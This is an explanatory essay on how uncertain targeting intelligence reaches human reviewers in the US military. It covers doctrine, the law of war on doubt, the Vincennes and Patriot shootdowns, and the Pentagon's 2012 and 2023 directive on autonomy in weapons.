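# Human Review of Uncertain Targeting Intelligence, and Why Militaries Prefer to Overcollect

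## How uncertain targeting intelligence reaches a human reviewer

Military targeting is the process by which armed forces choose what to attack and how. It relies on intelligence such as aerial and satellite images, intercepted signals, and reports from informants, most of which is uncertain to some degree. Over roughly the past decade, several armed forces have used software to search this material first and to find and rank possible targets. Such software is a decision-support system, which recommends targets but leaves the attack to people. An autonomous weapon system, by contrast, can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it.

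Either kind of system can raise a false alarm, by flagging something that is not a target, or miss a real target. Militaries often prefer false alarms, so they gather more data and flag more candidates than they expect to need, a practice called overcollection. To remove the errors before anyone fires, they rely on deferral, a rule under which the system passes uncertain cases to a person. This works only as well as that person's review. How good the review can be depends on the steps between a detection and a strike, and on what the law requires of the people who take them.

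### From detection to strike

The fullest public account of the American procedure is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the doctrine for operations that involve more than one service. The Pentagon revised it in September 2024 and April 2026, but neither revision is public, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report from June 2026. The procedure described here is therefore the 2018 version, and details may have changed.

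Suppose a drone films a large covered vehicle beside a warehouse. Detection software marks the vehicle and attaches a confidence score, a number meant to show how likely the detection is to be correct. If the score falls below the threshold the operators have set, nobody sees the mark, so the least certain detections are filtered out before human review begins.

If the mark does appear, an analyst has to work out what the vehicle is. Voss (2025), in *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* (international humanitarian law, the law of war), gives nearly the same example, in which an image may show a missile support vehicle or a large civilian van. A photograph captures one moment and cannot show what is inside a vehicle. An analyst who is unsure can ask for another kind of intelligence, such as a search for military radar emissions at the same coordinates. This is the first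 point at which a person can send the case back for more work, and a delay at this stage does relatively little harm.

But aircraft and satellites are scarce, so US commanders rank such requests by priority, and the priorities mostly concern the enemy. Voss, an intelligence officer in the US Air Force Reserve, notes that civilian objects rarely appear among them, so forces collect less about civilian life in the area. A military can therefore overcollect on possible launchers and still know very little about the vans.

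The analyst must then put the remaining doubt into words, and much of it can be lost at this step. American intelligence standards separate the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the judgement, but analysts sometimes mix the two scales. "Likely" can mean as little as a 55 per cent chance, which may surprise some readers. Commanders speak of being "reasonably certain", and the Pentagon acknowledged in 2022 that its intelligence and operations staffs did not use the same terms for certainty. Voss also describes a tendency to either accept or reject evidence of doubtful reliability entirely, because probabilities are hard to keep in mind. An analyst may report that a vehicle is probably a launcher, and the commander's staff may hear simply that it is one.

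If the case for the vehicle looks good enough, staff nominate it for target development and open an electronic folder on it. They record what it is, where it is, what it does for the enemy and which sources support each point. Once the folder meets a set standard, staff add the vehicle to a list of candidate targets. Two checks may follow.

In vetting, the earlier check, agencies across the intelligence community assess whether the target matches its description in the folder. Vetting is optional, and the Joint Chiefs advise commanders to reserve it for targets with a high risk of mischaracterisation or with both civilian and military uses. They reason that vetting every target would overload the analysts and leave too little time for the hardest cases. Under the doctrine, the agencies' responses clarify the uncertainty for the commander but do not change the authority to engage, so the commander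 may proceed even if the responses are unfavourable.

Validation is a stronger check, because a candidate that fails it does not reach the list of approved targets. Staff confirm that the candidate serves the commander's objectives and that an attack would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the official directives on when, where, how and against whom troops may use force. Military lawyers advise but do not make the decision. A candidate that passes with conditions goes onto a separate restricted list. Staff also keep a no-strike list of hospitals, schools, embassies and other protected places, and its usefulness depends on its accuracy. Voss recalls that one cause of NATO's 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade was that none of the databases used for checking held the embassy's correct location.

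Next, planners match a weapon to the target and estimate the harm to civilians nearby. If they expect the harm to exceed the limit for that theatre of war, the case goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President. Because referral depends on expected harm, doubt about a target's identity may not trigger it. Voss points out that if analysts have mistaken a house for part of a military compound, the estimate leaves the house out. Such an error makes the strike look safer than it is, so referral becomes less likely.

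The commander then decides. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) draws on interviews and conversations with more than fifty military practitioners to describe the equivalent step in NATO. A board of advisers and national representatives presents each target to the commander, who may approve it, disapprove it or suspend it, for instance because the intelligence is too thin. Suspension, the most formal kind of deferral, sends the target back without requiring anyone to declare it civilian.

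Under the American doctrine, those carrying out an approved attack must still positively identify the target and keep checking for changes during the engagement. Some targets have waited weeks or months by then, and a building may have changed hands or filled with people, so Voss recommends that staff review approved targets at reasonable intervals. The pilot or drone crew may be the last people able to notice a change, but they have the least time and usually the narrowest view.

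### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

The procedure above is deliberate targeting, which builds target lists in advance. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that appear during operations, or that planners identified too late to include. The difference is the time available, and the U.S. Air Force's *Annex 3-60 Targeting* warns against equating the two with fixed and moving targets. A mobile launcher can go through deliberate targeting if there is enough time to add it to a plan. An earlier edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* introduced the current names to replace "planned" and "immediate", which were arguably clearer.

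Dynamic targeting usually falls within the current day's operations and has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. In the first step, staff sort each new detection into one of five groups: targets already planned, targets that need dynamic targeting now, targets that can wait for the deliberate process, non-targets, and unknowns. They discard non-targets or add them to the no-strike list. If a detection is unknown, a category many automated systems lack, staff must continue looking.

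Staff estimate a target's window of vulnerability, the period in which they can still hit it, and every other step has to fit within it. Validation against the law of war and the rules of engagement still takes place, but in a shorter form. If one aircraft carries both the sensor and the weapon, finding and fixing the target can happen almost at once and, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, approval becomes much abbreviated. Voss adds that a compressed timeline can rush the check of existing intelligence and also rule out collecting more. The analyst looking at the covered vehicle may know which radar search would settle the question but have no time to order it.

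The same doctrine tells commanders to weigh the risk to civilians against the danger of leaving a time-sensitive target alone. It says a commander in a major war might accept more risk to civilians in order to strike an enemy's weapons of mass destruction quickly. This is defensible, because a missed launcher can kill people too. But it makes the harm from a missed target an official factor in the decision when it is hardest to get evidence about whether the target is a false alarm.

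Forces use dynamic targeting for fleeting opportunities, but also when they run out of prepared targets. Studying an enemy's air defences or fuel supply well enough to choose targets can take many months, and Ekelhof notes that alliance politics often prevents NATO from starting this work before a war begins. Forces may then use up their prepared targets within days or weeks and spend the rest of the campaign reacting to targets as they appear. This is partly why software that produces candidate targets quickly is attractive. Self-defence falls almost entirely outside the targeting procedure, so a crew that believes a missile is coming at it doesn't go through boards or target lists.

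### In, on and out of the loop

Debates about autonomy usually describe the human role with three phrases. With a human in the loop, the system cannot attack until a person approves. With a human on the loop, it attacks unless a person stops it. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves the individual attack or supervises it with the means to intervene. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) explains that the first two correspond roughly to the Pentagon's categories of semi-autonomous and operator-supervised weapons.

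The phrases describe how a force uses a weapon, so the same hardware can fall under more than one of them. Anduril, an American defence company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop. But its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must still make the final decision on whether to engage, which puts the person in the loop. A change of policy could move the drone between these categories without any change to its hardware.

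The phrases are less informative for decision-support systems. Such software does not fire weapons, so a person is always in the loop at the moment of attack, and a government can truthfully say so about any strike. Ekelhof argues that the debate has concentrated on the wrong stage. In Ekelhof's account, intelligence staff perform some 85 to 90 per cent of targeting, and targets are largely selected in the months or days before anyone assigns a weapon. If software has shaped the candidate list, the folder and the ranking, it has already narrowed the choices by the time the commander gives approval. Ekelhof does not conclude that humans must lose control, and thinks better information could increase it. But a person's presence at the last step is weak evidence of whether humans have kept control.

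The two kinds of system also give reviewers different tasks. An operator supervising a weapon has to notice when it is about to do something wrong and stop it, while an officer reading a recommendation has to decide whether to believe it. Evidence and rules about one task apply only partly to the other. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy covers weapons, and according to Just Security, it is unclear how it applies to AI agents that propose courses of action to commanders.

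The April 2026 revision of the targeting doctrine may make the distinction even less clear. According to NDTV, a chapter on the future of targeting contrasts present practice, in which a human initiates actions, with future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In the terms above, that is a move from in the loop to on the loop. The document also cautions against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight. Asked about the text, a Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The reply is consistent with the chapter if the official was describing the present and the chapter describes the future.

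### What the law requires when doubt remains

The main treaty rules are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 50(1), attackers must consider a person a civilian if there is doubt. Under Article 52(3), if there is doubt about how the enemy is using an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house, a school or a place of worship, attackers must presume that it is not being used to contribute effectively to military action. Article 57(2)(a)(i) requires those who plan or decide on an attack to first "do everything feasible to verify" that the objectives are military and that neither civilians nor specially protected objects are among them.

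The presumptions and the duty to verify apply to different amounts of doubt. In a 1987 commentary that Voss quotes, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) took the view that even slight doubt obliges planners to call for additional information and, if necessary, order further reconnaissance. Slight doubt therefore requires further checking but does not by itself forbid the attack. If doubt remains after every feasible check, the presumption decides the case, but the treaty gives no figure for how much doubt is enough. In guidance published in 2009, the ICRC rejected any comparison with the strict standard of a criminal trial and called for the certainty that people can reasonably achieve in the circumstances. When experts met to discuss how to judge commanders' decisions, every standard they suggested included some version of "reasonable", "honest" or both, but they did not agree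 on a single standard.

The United States is not a party to the Protocol. It accepts a customary duty to take feasible precautions to verify targets, but for years it resisted a presumption of civilian status. A commentary in *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a series from West Point's Lieber Institute, recounts that the original 2015 edition of the Pentagon's Law of War Manual cited the Protocol's rules on doubt but denied that customary law contained any such presumption. The department worried that a presumption would reward defenders who fail to keep soldiers and weapons apart from civilians, and so put more civilians at risk.

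On 31 July 2023 the Department of Defense reversed this. Under section 5.4.3.2 of its manual, commanders "must presume that persons or objects are protected" from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. Another commentary in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* reproduces the section. The presumption is the starting point for a judgement in good faith. The department also added a section on feasible precautions for verifying targets, as its general counsel announced in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*. In its public notice, the department said that commanders could still act "at the speed of relevance".

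Practitioners objected to the revision. A former military legal adviser wrote in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DOD Manual Revision* that doubt almost always exists in targeting, and that lawyers must now tell commanders to presume civilian status without being able to say how much certainty overcomes the presumption. Duke University's *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) called the change a mistake that could endanger both groups. Others thought little had changed. Voss argued in Lawfare in 2023, among other things, that the previous text had all but stated the presumption already, although the Army's own legal deskbook did not apply it to objects.

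The legal adviser has identified a real gap, because the rule does not say how probable something must be before a report "indicates" it. Suppose an analyst judges it "likely", at 55 per cent, that the covered vehicle is a launcher. On a loose reading, that report indicates a launcher. A strict reading would find doubt, since the same report leaves a 45 per cent chance that the vehicle is a civilian van. A single figure for all cases would probably be worse, because decision-makers also have to consider urgency and the harm an error either way would cause. But without any figure, two commanders with the same folder can reach opposite decisions and both claim to have followed the rule.

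Voss reads the good-faith standard as requiring choices that are both honest and reasonable, but others have argued that its wording permits a wholly subjective test. The difference matters considerably for the review of machine advice, because an officer who sincerely trusted a recommendation and checked nothing would pass a test of honesty but might well fail a test of reasonableness.

Rules of this kind also depend on people whose job is to raise doubts, and the Pentagon now has fewer of them. Human Rights Watch (2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had removed senior military lawyers without publicly citing misconduct, replaced the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force, and abolished teams meant to limit civilian harm. ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (2026) describes a memo from early 2025 in which Central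 Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, warned that cutting its civilian-harm staff of 16 would increase the risk of target misidentification. Hegseth reduced the whole programme to a handful of people, though the Pentagon may now partly revive it. These changes do not alter the legal standard, but they reduce the information that could show a commander that the vehicle is a van.

### Meaningful human control and four questions

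Campaigners against autonomous weapons use the phrase "meaningful human control" to describe what a person must contribute to an attack. The idea is that a person should truly decide on the attack, not just press a button to approve whatever appears on a screen. Writers on the subject generally credit the phrase to Article 36, a small British disarmament organisation that used it in 2013 when criticising the British government's policy on such weapons. That same year, the states that belong to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to discuss the weapons formally.

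The phrase came into wide use without agreement on what it meant. The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to Just Security, the US delegation said in 2016 that this wording was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the setting. Ekelhof found in 2018 that states and commentators agreed neither on what such terms meant nor on what people should control: the weapon, its critical functions or each individual attack. The phrase therefore identifies a problem but provides no test for judging a particular strike.

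The targeting procedure and the law on doubt suggest four practical questions, which apply both to a weapon's operator and to an officer reading recommendations from software.

1. Did the reviewer have information that the machine had not supplied? A person who sees only the image and the score can check little beyond whether the label fits the picture. Voss's advice on verification is to seek intelligence of a different kind, to list other identifications that would fit the evidence and to consult the no-strike list. All of these require a source outside the original detection.

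2. Was there enough time? Because the legal duty extends only to feasible checks, haste reduces what the law demands as well as what the reviewer can find out. It matters whether the enemy imposed the haste or the commander chose it. Voss notes that decision-makers often want answers sooner than the situation requires.

3. Did the reviewer have the authority to refuse? Analysts, vetting agencies and lawyers can object, but in the American procedure the commander may overrule them. A review by somebody who can only comment is advice.

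4. Does a record show that refusals happened? A reviewer who has approved every one of a hundred recommendations may have had excellent software or may have checked nothing, and the approvals alone cannot settle which. Refusals need careful reading too, since a system with a low threshold will produce many obvious false alarms that anyone would reject. The most useful record gives the reason for each refusal and shows what later turned out to be true, including for the cases that the reviewer let through.

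## The Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns

A crew has minutes or seconds to review the evidence when it believes an aircraft or missile is about to attack. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, with about 290 people on board. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. None of the three aircraft was attacking, and in each case someone could have prevented the launch.

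The human role differed between the two systems. The Vincennes carried Aegis, which combines radar, displays and weapon control. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from an American advocacy group, lists both Aegis and Patriot among the systems that can select and engage targets on their own under defined conditions. Aegis did not do so that day. The captain was in the loop because he had to turn a key before the ship could fire. In its automatic mode, Patriot is an autonomous weapon system with its operators on the loop.

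### Iran Air Flight 655

Most public knowledge of the case comes from the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the investigation. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, and Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, added their own opinions. Fogarty's team could compare the crew's memories with the ship's data tapes, which held the position, height and radio codes of the aircraft that Aegis tracked.

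The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas at 10:17 local time, 27 minutes late. Military aircraft used the same airport, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there. The ship's Aegis system picked up the airliner 47 nautical miles away. The radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one, and one of them labelled the track "unknown-assumed enemy" as the airliner left the coast.

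Aircraft can identify themselves through IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio system that replies to a query with a code. The airliner replied in Mode III, the civilian mode, until the missiles hit it. Iranian military aircraft sometimes used Mode III too, so this did not prove that it was civilian. About three minutes into the flight, the ship's identification supervisor reported a reply in Mode II, a military mode, with a code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. Airbus, which built the airliner, had never delivered an aircraft with Mode II.

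The probable cause was a setting on the supervisor's console. His IFF unit accepted replies only from a chosen distance, and that distance did not update as an aircraft moved. He selected the airliner near Bandar Abbas and left the setting unchanged for almost 90 seconds. Radio signals were travelling unusually far that morning, so a military aircraft on the ground may have answered instead. Nobody could verify this, though Crist found it plausible. The main Aegis computers never attached a Mode II reply to the airliner. But several people had heard "F-14" over the internal circuits, and an operator put that label on the large screens the captain and his senior officers were using.

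The crew also came to believe the aircraft was diving towards them. When it was about 15 miles away, a petty officer who coordinated tactical information began reporting repeatedly that it was losing height. According to the tapes, it climbed from 11,230 feet at 16 miles to 12,950 feet at 10 miles, when the crew fired the first missile. The petty officer's own console would have displayed the correct height. The captain's chief adviser on air threats had the same information in front of him but passed on the report without checking it.

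A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested that the petty officer, having decided that the aircraft was an F-14, may have unconsciously distorted the data to fit, which they called "scenario fulfillment." Fogarty also allowed for a simpler explanation, a mix-up between the range and altitude figures. Memory errors later added to the confusion. One supervisor recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet, which was a real reading, but from 33 seconds after the missile struck, as the aircraft fell.

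The displays made such errors easier. The large screens could not show altitude in real time, so the crew had to check a small readout for it. One screen showed the airliner's route as a single line, although the corridor was 20 miles wide. The captain, Will Rogers, had seen airliners keep to the centre of their routes, so he took this plane's deviation of three or four miles as evidence that it was not an airliner, even though it was well inside the corridor.

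About 18 miles away, operators on the frigate USS Sides judged the same track a routine civilian flight. Their captain classed it as no threat, partly because his ship had detected no fighter radar. Rogers had also noticed the lack of radar signals and had delayed firing because of it, but he knew that F-14s could fly with their radars off. The comparison is a little unfair to Rogers, because the captain of the Sides also relied on how far from his own ship the aircraft would pass, while the Vincennes was in a gun battle and the aircraft was heading straight for it.

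Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Crist thought the final report of a dive may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, since only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first such report and the decision to fire, and an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack. He also argued that, without the F-14 label, the crew would have treated the track as "unidentified assumed hostile" and probably acted the same way. He said Rogers could suspect the aircraft "until proved otherwise", and that no such proof came.

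If Crowe was right, the starting assumption did more damage than either mistake. The crew presumed that an approaching aircraft was not civilian if it did not answer the ship's warnings, which is the opposite of Additional Protocol I's presumption of civilian status. The warnings were a poor test because they did not make clear which aircraft the ship was addressing, and Fogarty concluded that the airliner's pilot was probably too busy after take-off to be monitoring the emergency frequency.

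### The Patriot batteries in Iraq

Patriot is a ground-based system of radars, control stations and missile launchers. Its computer classifies each object it tracks by flight path and other features, including whether the object answers an identification friend or foe (IFF) query. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise the launch. In automatic mode, Patriot fires unless an operator halts the engagement.

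John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had studied Patriot since the late 1970s. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in a lower and more crowded part of the sky, where it is easier to mistake one object for another. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews used it in 1991 against Iraqi Scud missiles, and Hawley thinks the experience left the Army complacent. In 1992 he urged caution about the automatic mode, without success.

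In 2003 the Patriot batteries' task was to stop ballistic missiles. They had no general air-defence role, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions. Early on 23 March, local time, a Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile coming directly at the battery.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The classification criteria were very broad because they were based on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado's descent met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. Like a low threshold, broad criteria make the system less likely to miss an unusual missile but more likely to flag a friendly aircraft.

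The crew sent an IFF query and got no answer. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted mode, but the battery did not have the codes for it. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they launched. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little emphasis on recognising false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

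Commanders then wanted a person to check the target again before any launch. According to Hawley, they had batteries put their launchers on standby, so that Patriot could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready. This arrangement was in force in April when radar interference produced a false ballistic-missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so his order had the same effect as approval to fire. The first available launcher fired, and the missile destroyed the F/A-18.

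The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, identified three shortfalls. The encrypted IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Patriot batteries, Navy ships and radar aircraft shared too little information. Patriot's largely automatic operation was suited to a heavy missile attack, but the campaign involved nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles and some 41,000 coalition sorties.

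Those numbers are much of the reason it is hard to supervise a system that is usually right. Two mistaken shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is roughly one in 20,000. But Hawley counts only 11 engagements in all, so nearly one in five was against a friendly aircraft. A crew could watch Patriot handle friendly traffic correctly for weeks and still have good reason to doubt it when it recommended firing. The crew that shot down the Tornado had even more reason for doubt, since the Board's summary mentions no engagement of a real anti-radiation missile.

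Crews struggle to sustain such doubt on a long watch. In 2004 a general described the job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic" and asked how to make crews vigilant at the right time. Hawley thought the Army had trusted the automation naively, had not prepared its crews to supervise it, and had not accepted that supervising a nearly autonomous system is different work from operating one by hand. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019) makes a similar argument, though without experimental evidence, that continuous use builds trust until people hand over responsibility and turn their attention elsewhere.

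### Operator error and design error

The Vincennes shootdown supports the simplest lesson, which is that the human failed. Fogarty found that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. The crew believed one another over the system's correct altitude reading, so this was not automation bias in the usual sense. Crist formally censured the air-threat adviser for not checking, although the Secretary of Defense withdrew the censure on Crowe's advice.

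A competing lesson is that the systems' design left people nothing useful to do. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses both shootdowns to argue that flaws in how militaries buy systems and develop software contribute to accidents. ARI goes further and treats the risks as "upstream design problems, not operator problems", because the conditions for oversight are largely fixed by the time a system enters service.

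ARI's version is too strong when applied to the Vincennes. The adviser had time to check the readout, and a glance would have shown that the report of a dive was false. Even so, the investigators recommended changes to the equipment, which suggests that human error was not the whole problem. Fogarty asked the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screens and to look for a way to make the IFF setting follow the selected aircraft. Crowe wanted the screens to indicate whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

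The design argument is much stronger for Patriot. Hawley complains that its automatic mode had few "decision leverage points", places where an operator could influence an engagement the computer was running. The algorithms also handled ambiguity badly, so a doubtful track could look like a firm one to the crew. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 saw a symbol for an incoming missile, and everything they had learned gave them reason to believe it. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons has since set out when a system should request input from its operator.

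"Design" here has to include more than hardware and software, because the Army chose the training, and commanders chose the standby arrangement without making sure that everyone understood what "ready" would do. The British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the Tornado's loss had no single cause, and named the failed IFF, the wide criteria and the rules of engagement as contributing factors. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that American investigators had found no negligence. That seems fair to the crew, but the fact that they followed the rules does little to justify the rules.

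The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control over Patriot, with new software, displays and training to support it. The Ministry of Defence said in May 2004 that it was carrying out the British recommendations, which included an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure. The British measures instead reduce the number of ambiguous tracks the missile crew has to judge, by helping aircraft identify themselves properly.

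### The military case for speed

Militaries reply that missile defence cannot wait for a long review. Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage or deaths. Even Hawley accepts that a ballistic-missile engagement is too complex and too short for a person to control each step. Crowe made a similar point about the Gulf, where an Iranian Silkworm missile might reach a ship within seconds of launch. He wrote that commanding officers "do not have the luxury" of resolving every uncertainty before they act.

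This is a good reason to automate defence against ballistic missiles, but it does not apply equally to all three shootdowns. A crew that hesitates under a heavy missile attack may die. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado saw a symbol for a single missile, and a short delay would probably have corrected the mistake. The F/A-18 shootdown is a harder case for critics of automation, because the false track looked like the kind of threat that leaves no time to deliberate. More time might not have helped that crew unless another radar could have shown that the missile did not exist.

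People can do some of the review before battle. Feldman and colleagues describe how, before each deployment, a board of officers and senior enlisted crew on an Aegis ship prepares settings for automated behaviour that the captain can later activate. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the Navy's policies for Aegis with the Army's for Patriot. Settings chosen in advance can be narrower when the known threat is narrow, as the British inquiry wanted for Patriot, but their quality depends on how well the crew predicts what it will meet.

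### Applying the four questions

The four questions from the previous section, about information, time, authority and records, help to separate these failures.

The crew of the Vincennes used little of the independent information within reach. An officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers acknowledged him by raising a hand. The crew also asked the task force commander, an admiral at Bahrain, to agree to the engagement. He agreed on condition that they warn the aircraft first, but he had no usable live data link and could not check what they told him, so his approval relied on their information. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado was short of information for a different reason. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The Ministry of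 Defence thought a wider picture would probably have helped the crew to recognise a friendly aircraft.

Time was short in all three cases, though some of the haste was avoidable. Rogers learned of the possible threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire, but the gunboats took up most of his attention, and Crist estimated that he really had less than a minute to decide. The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional education, gives three minutes between the Tornado's classification and its destruction, while the British inquiry put the time available for the decision at one minute. The figures may measure different intervals. Either way, training the crew to engage early took away time they might otherwise have had.

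Rogers and the Patriot crews had the authority to hold fire, so a lack of authority was not the main problem. Rogers had already declined his air-threat adviser's request to fire at 20 miles. Patriot operators could stop an automatic engagement and even abort a missile in flight, but this power is of little use to an operator who does not know he has just given permission to fire. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not used it in the F/A-18 case. Hawley considered this unfair and an example of hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

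The records are better for the Vincennes than for Patriot. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts that Crowe first told the public the aircraft had been diving outside its normal corridor. Fogarty's report, which drew on the tapes, contradicted him, but the tapes could not show what the captain and his closest advisers had called up on their own consoles. For Patriot, the Defense Science Board's public summary gives no count of the tracks that crews declined to engage, so outsiders cannot tell how often human review prevented a mistake.

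The Navy had recorded 150 challenges by American ships to aircraft in the Gulf in the month before the shootdown. Of these, 125 were to Iranian military aircraft and only two to commercial ones, which may help explain why the crew so readily believed the aircraft was an F-14. But the last confirmed Iranian air attack on shipping had been in February. This record gave Rogers some reason to doubt that even a real F-14 would attack, though he could hardly have relied on it in the middle of a gun battle.

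## The Pentagon directive on autonomy in weapons

In 2003, Patriot's software could show its crew a doubtful track as if it were a firm one. Nine years later, in November 2012, the Pentagon issued DoD Directive 3000.09, the American policy on autonomy in weapons, which includes a general rule on when a weapon must stop and get input from its operator. The department revised the directive in January 2023. *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023), written by the leader of the original drafting group, calls the revision the first major update.

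A directive is an internal order that the department can rewrite without asking Congress. This one applies to the design, testing, purchase and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Semi-autonomous weapons are meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected.

### The operator-input clause

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required a weapon to complete its engagements in a timeframe consistent with what its commander and operator intended. If it could not, it had to end the engagement or "seek additional human operator input" before continuing. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) added a geographic area and other "environmental and operational constraints" to these limits. A weapon that cannot keep to them must now "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement".

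An example from Just Security illustrates how the clause works. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of enemy tanks, which aerial reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover.

The clause starts from the intentions of the commander and the operator, which somebody has to turn into limits a machine can measure. A time limit or a map boundary is easy to measure, but "those tanks and no others" is much harder, because nothing about a lone tank behind a barn shows that it belonged to the formation. If the brigade specified only an hour and a valley, the drones could hunt single tanks without exceeding their limits. Just Security finds it uncertain whether the swarm should have authority to do this, and unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible if the swarm then broke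 the law of war.

The next words, "if unable to do so", require the weapon to stop when it cannot keep to its limits. Doubt about what the target is does not by itself require it to stop. The clause contains no confidence score or threshold, though a commander could supply one as an operational constraint, for instance by forbidding attacks on anything the software scores below a given figure. Even then, the weapon would continue if the software gave a wrong target a high score. The British Tornado met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, so this clause would probably not have stopped the engagement, although narrower criteria might have.

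Once the trigger is met, the weapon can either end the engagement or get an answer from its operator, and designers can choose which. Under the earlier wording, "seek", a weapon could arguably send a request for input and then carry on without a reply. The change to "obtain" means that somebody has to reply, so silence does not count as permission, whereas in Patriot's automatic mode it does.

But the department does not define "input". A designer could send the operator the same image and label the weapon already has and ask for a yes or no. The clause gives the operator the authority to refuse, but it does not guarantee independent information or a minimum time to think.

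Other parts of the directive fill some of this gap. Displays and controls must make clear which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take by itself, which addresses the kind of confusion behind the F/A-18 shootdown. The department also wants data sources that the relevant staff can audit and explain, and the armed services must certify that operators have had suitable training.

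The 2023 revision lowered the standard of proof. In 2012 testing and training had to "ensure" that weapons behaved as the clause required, and now they have to provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapons will do so. The new wording is more realistic, since no test programme can guarantee how a weapon will behave in battle. It also leaves the department to decide how much confidence is sufficient.

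The directive's glossary limits the scope of the clause on minimising failures. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives. The Department of Defense adds that this does not mean "the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets", so its definition of safety also takes missed targets into account.

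The other definition covers an "unintended engagement", the use of force against people or things that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. The captain of the Vincennes meant to destroy the aircraft his ship was tracking but was wrong about what it was, so his mistake may not meet the definition. The directive deals mainly with machines that don't do what people intend, and much less with people who act on a false belief.

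### Appropriate levels of human judgment

The clause serves a broader requirement that designers let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The glossary does not define the phrase. According to Just Security, the right level depends partly on what the weapon is for, where it operates, how it might fail and how much time there is to engage.

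The wording refers to the use of force in general, not to each attack. A commander might exercise judgement by choosing the weapon, the area and the hours of operation, without ever seeing the targets. Aegis crews, for example, exercise judgement through the settings they prepare before a deployment.

The directive does not require a human in the loop. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that needs no further human intervention after activation, and it sets out how officials can approve such a weapon. If a person had to approve every attack, no weapon could meet the definition and the approval procedure would never apply.

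Just Security interprets the directive to mean that the US military does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and knows of no report that it has deployed one. The Pentagon has not said this directly. Even if Just Security is right, three senior officials could change current practice by approving such a weapon.

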